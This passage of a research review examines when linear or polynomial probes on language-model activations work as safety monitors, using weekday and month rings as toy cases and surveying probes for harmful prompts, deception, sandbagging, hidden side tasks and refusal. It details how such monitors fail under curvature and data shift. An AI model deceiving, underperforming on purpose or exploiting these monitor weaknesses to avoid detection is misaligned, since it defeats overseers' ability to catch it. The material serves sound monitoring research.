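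Even when a linear probe can separate two groups of days in principle, the separation may be hard to read in practice. On evenly spaced days, a least-squares fit to the first harmonic explains 65% of the variance in a weekend label but only 5% of the variance in a Monday-Wednesday-Friday label, for which the third harmonic explains 84%. If the third harmonic is weak in the activations, the probe has to amplify it, which also amplifies the noise in the same dimensions.

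Weekday rings in real models may well extend beyond two dimensions, since Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's weekday loop bends out of its plane. A linear probe trained on whole activations, rather than on a two-dimensional projection, might therefore separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

### Even spreads, radius and pairs of angles

The simplest linear probe uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes, w = μ₁ − μ₀. It fails if the flagged positions are spread evenly around the ring. Suppose a monitor should flag the first month of each quarter (January, April, July and October). On a flat ring, these months form a square, and their average is the centre of the ring. The other eight months also average to the centre, so w is zero.

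A probe trained differently would hardly do better. The best single arc gets nine of the twelve months right, and flagging nothing gets eight. The two averages differ only in the fourth harmonic, so a linear probe could detect this label if the model represented that harmonic strongly enough.

Seven days evenly spaced on a circle cannot be split into two groups with the same average position, but some splits come close. The average of Monday, Wednesday and Friday is 0.32 radii from the average of the other four days, compared with 1.26 radii between the averages of the weekend and the working week.

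A signal carried by the radius causes a different problem. Suppose certain cases lie on a ring of radius 1 and uncertain cases on a ring of radius 0.75, which is about how far Llama's weekday activations shrank when a sentence left the day open. Any straight line that cuts off some of the uncertain cases also cuts off some of the certain ones, because the outer ring surrounds the inner one. In the other direction, a line that avoids every uncertain case catches only 23% of the certain ones. A quadratic probe separates them completely, since the squared radius is

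(u·(x − c))² + (v·(x − c))²

A linear probe could still work if the radius changes along with position on a linear direction. In the cone that Engels and colleagues described for weekdays, intensity sets the radius but also varies along its own direction, so a linear probe can read it.

Conditions on two angles are even harder for a linear probe to detect. On a torus made of separate rings for the day of the week and the hour, the probe's score would be a function of the day plus a function of the hour. This sum can pick out weekend nights, when both parts are high. It cannot flag both weekend nights and weekday daytimes while leaving weekend daytimes and weekday nights unflagged. The scores of the first two combinations add up to the same total as the scores of the other two, so the first two cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative.

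The probe needs coordinates that mix the two angles, such as cos α cos β. The activations may already include these, or a quadratic probe can compute them. Adding higher harmonics of each angle does not help, because the score would still be a function of α plus a function of β.

A linear monitor can therefore work on a curved representation. It fails when no flat boundary in the dimensions that the curve occupies can separate the flagged positions from the rest, but many useful labels do have such a boundary.

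A curve can also make a probe fail outside the range of its training data. On the weekday ring, a probe that uses the direction from Monday to Tuesday rises only 62% as much from Tuesday to Wednesday as it does from Monday to Tuesday. From Thursday to Friday it falls by 90% of that amount, so it ranks the two days backwards. Sarfati and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure in their probes for the mean of a list of numbers.

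### Polynomial probes

A polynomial probe can compute harmonics that are missing from the model's activations. For example, cos²θ equals (1 + cos 2θ)/2, so squaring a coordinate of a flat ring produces the second harmonic. A polynomial probe of degree K on a flat ring can flag as many arcs as a linear probe on a ring with K harmonics.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested this on artificial data. The labels alternated around a circle of 2N points, so each label occupied N separate arcs. For every N from 2 to 8, a polynomial of degree N − 1 performed at chance and could not fit its training points, while one of degree N classified at least 98.5% of held-out points correctly. This matches the count of zeros.

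The paper also gives a theoretical reason for preferring linear and polynomial probes. If two models always give the same output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If a good family of probes contains a probe for one model, it should also contain an equivalent probe for the other. The paper proves that if such a family is also a finite-dimensional vector space of functions, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes as the simplest useful case.

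This is a better argument for linear probes than convenience, but it does not rule out small neural networks as probes. Such networks do not form a vector space, so the theorem does not apply to them, and their first layer can absorb an affine map anyway. The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer, and many monitors read earlier layers.

A full quadratic probe is rarely practical because with 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. A low-rank probe instead multiplies a few linear scores together. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compared the three kinds of probe on detecting whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 linear probe scores from the two words as input. In three Pythia models, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, the full quadratic probe 0.82 to 0.87, and a low-rank probe with a single product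 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it was probably overfitting.

The paper's safety example combines two scores, one for whether a request is risky and one for whether the model refused it. The monitor should flag risky requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. A linear combination of the scores reached an AUC of 0.906, while their product reached 0.976. The condition is the same kind as the one on days and hours but needs only two ordinary directions, so a quadratic probe's success is not evidence of a curved representation.

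### Small gains on harmful requests

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested polynomial probes as monitors for harmful prompts. They call their design a truncated polynomial classifier. If z is the average activation over all the tokens in a prompt, the score is

s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction. They trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one degree at a time, so a monitor can stop after any degree and still have a working classifier.

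The training data came from WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many written to be difficult. The table shows F1 scores on the collection's 1,700 test prompts. F1 is high only if a monitor catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Linear | Quadratic terms only | Small neural network | Polynomial of degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
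| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The full polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. Changing the test data made a much larger difference. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on prompts held out from the training collection, but about 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set. The polynomials dropped by about as much.

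The improvement was larger for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. Each category contains only a fraction of the 1,700 prompts, so these figures are less certain than the overall scores.

The polynomial also did better on ToxicChat, a different set of prompts. It caught 82% of the toxic prompts with 8.0% false alarms, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not have produced both improvements. Many of the remaining false alarms reflect different rules about what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers harmless, but the probes flagged it.

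To limit the extra computation, the monitor can calculate the higher-degree terms only for prompts that the linear probe classifies with low confidence. In Gemma, this often matched the full polynomial's performance while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues cite the rings found by Engels and colleagues as a reason to look beyond linear probes, but they did not test whether harmful prompts lie on a curve. The gains could equally come from combinations of ordinary directions, as in the example of risk and refusal.

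### Deception probes and changed data

Comparisons on deception show even less benefit from nonlinear boundaries. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples and tested them on four different kinds of lie. The table shows AUCs for probes about two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The last column gives the AUC of a linear probe trained on each test set itself, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

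| Kind of lie | Linear | Quadratic | Truth and polarity plane | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false identity | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Across this layer and an earlier one, the quadratic probe beat the linear probe in three of eight comparisons, and both probes were worse than chance in all three. In Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe beat the linear probe on three of the four kinds of lie, but its best AUC was only 0.69. With so few training examples, the quadratic probe may have overfitted. Oldfield and colleagues had warned that polynomial probes might need stronger regularisation on small datasets.

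An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scores a lie as more honest than a truthful answer. A curved representation could cause this, just as the Monday-to-Tuesday direction puts Thursday and Friday in the wrong order. But the reversal could also come from some other feature that correlates with lying in the training data and with honesty in the test data. A test for curvature would need intermediate kinds of lie, to check whether the direction that best separates lies from truthful answers turns gradually from one kind to the next.

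In another study, a change in the data explains the failure better than curvature does. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations during deceptive role-play. The probes reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.87 on three other datasets, two of answers about insider trading and one in which the model underperformed on purpose. Linear probes trained on these datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so a flat boundary was available each time, but the role-play probes had learned a different one.

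Yoo and Skapars then looked for a better boundary among the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They used labelled target examples to choose components but still trained the probe only on role-play. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched those trained on the targets. In a version without target data, a language model picked the components that seemed to describe deception in general. This raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. All of these probes were linear, so better directions were enough to recover much of the lost accuracy.

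Negation is a simpler example of the same weakness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early truth probes failed on negated statements, perhaps because they had learned features that were merely correlated with truth in their training data. Lennart Bürger and colleagues addressed this by using separate directions for truth and negation, a method that Moustafa and colleagues tested as the truth and polarity plane. The two directions span a flat plane, so this fix does not need a curved boundary.

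Changing the prompts can affect a linear probe more than changing the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when moved from a base model to two models trained from it, even though the harmfulness direction had turned by up to 35°. But on an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

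*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* moved linear monitors between unrelated models by aligning only the directions that a set of probes uses. In a transfer from Qwen2.5 7B to Mistral 7B without any Mistral labels, AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.926 for toxicity and from 0.974 to 0.669 for jailbreaks. So linear probes can transfer between models, but each one needs testing again on the new model.

More expressive probes need not generalise any better, because their extra flexibility can also fit patterns that hold only in the training data.

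### Reading more tokens and layers

The strongest recent results come from larger training sets and from probes that use more of the activations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model knowingly says something false. They tested probes trained on this data on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. In SHADE-Arena, one of the two test environments, the probes' performance was still improving at the full training set size.

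The comparison covered four probe designs. The linear probe and the small neural network read one token at several layers. The covariance probe and the axial probe (a small transformer) read many tokens and layers together. On the larger models, all four had AUCs within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probe reached 0.89, the small neural network 0.94, and the other two 0.98.

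The gap between 0.89 and 0.94 is the best evidence here that a nonlinear boundary helps, because those two probes use the same activations. The further rise to 0.98 could come from the last two probes combining information across tokens and layers, or from their more complicated designs. None of the four results shows that deception lies on a curve, because the extra accuracy could come from combining several directions.

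The way a monitor combines tokens can matter as much as the shape of its boundary. Many monitors average over tokens. Averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores for a linear probe, but not for a quadratic one. If two tokens lie at opposite points on a ring of radius r, their average is at the centre, where the squared radius is zero, whereas averaging their squared radii gives r². Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations before applying their polynomials, so their monitor would lose this information.

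The covariance probe keeps some of the information that averaging loses, because covariance measures how the tokens spread around their average. Kramár and colleagues describe other recent monitors that weight tokens by attention or take a moving average over the text. These designs can help even if the concept has only one direction, so an improvement from them is not evidence of curvature.

### Several directions for refusal

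Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour that seems to need more than one direction. Earlier work had found that a single direction could control whether a model refused. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead found whole cones of directions, each of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the bᵢ are perpendicular, have length one, and are not all multiplied by zero. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and checked how intervening on them changed refusals. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

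A cone of this kind has flat sides, and one linear probe can detect every direction in it. A probe along the sum of the bᵢ gives each direction r in the cone the score λ₁ + … + λₙ, which is never smaller than the length of r. A probe trained on only one edge, b₁, gives every other edge a score of zero, so it is important to train a linear monitor on examples from the whole cone. This assumes that activations lie in the cone, but the experiment tested which directions change refusal, not where activations normally lie.

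*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found several directions, one for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, while those for refusing unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities were less similar to them. Steering with any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders showed that the different kinds shared a core of refusal features and added others of their own, which may explain this pattern. A probe for one kind of refusal could therefore miss part of another, even though each kind has a direction.

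Refusing a request also differs from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A monitor for harmful requests should read the harmfulness direction. A probe that uses the wrong direction or token would miss cases that the model does represent, and these misses could be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

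### Whether any safety concept is curved

Studies of deception and refusal have found several directions, planes and cones, but no ring or torus. If a polynomial or neural network monitor scored better than a linear one, that would not show that a ring or torus exists, because combinations of ordinary directions can produce the same gain. The strongest evidence would combine labelled examples from all around the proposed shape with an intervention showing that the model uses it.

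Mackey and colleagues search for curved content without first choosing a concept. If a concept has a single direction, strengthening it moves the activation along that direction, so the movement is parallel to the activation. On a ring centred at the origin, the movement is at right angles to the activation. They therefore split each activation into a part along the directions it can move in and a part perpendicular to them. In their small network for modular addition and copying, the first part was enough for copying and the second was enough for addition.

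They then tried splitting activations into straight and curved parts in three language models, using an averaged linear approximation of the later layers to see which words each part would favour. In Qwen2.5 7B, the straight part was at least as informative as the whole activation on all six tests, which included spotting typing errors and linking facts. On arithmetic, however, the curved part alone improved the readout in OLMo 2 7B, and Llama 3.2 3B seemed to need both parts. The method is approximate, and a linear readout favours linear content. None of the six tests concerned harm or deception.

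A linear probe may be good enough even for a concept that is an angle. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language models for directions and angles of rotation. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall than linear ones, but both led to the same conclusions about where in the models this information appears.

Many safety properties also have a low end and a high end. The severity of a harmful request, for example, runs from mild to extreme, so if a model represents it on a curve, the curve is more likely to be open than a ring. A monitor for severe requests would then only need to separate one end of the curve from the rest. A linear monitor may do this easily even if the curve winds. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character count on a winding curve, and a linear probe still read the count accurately.
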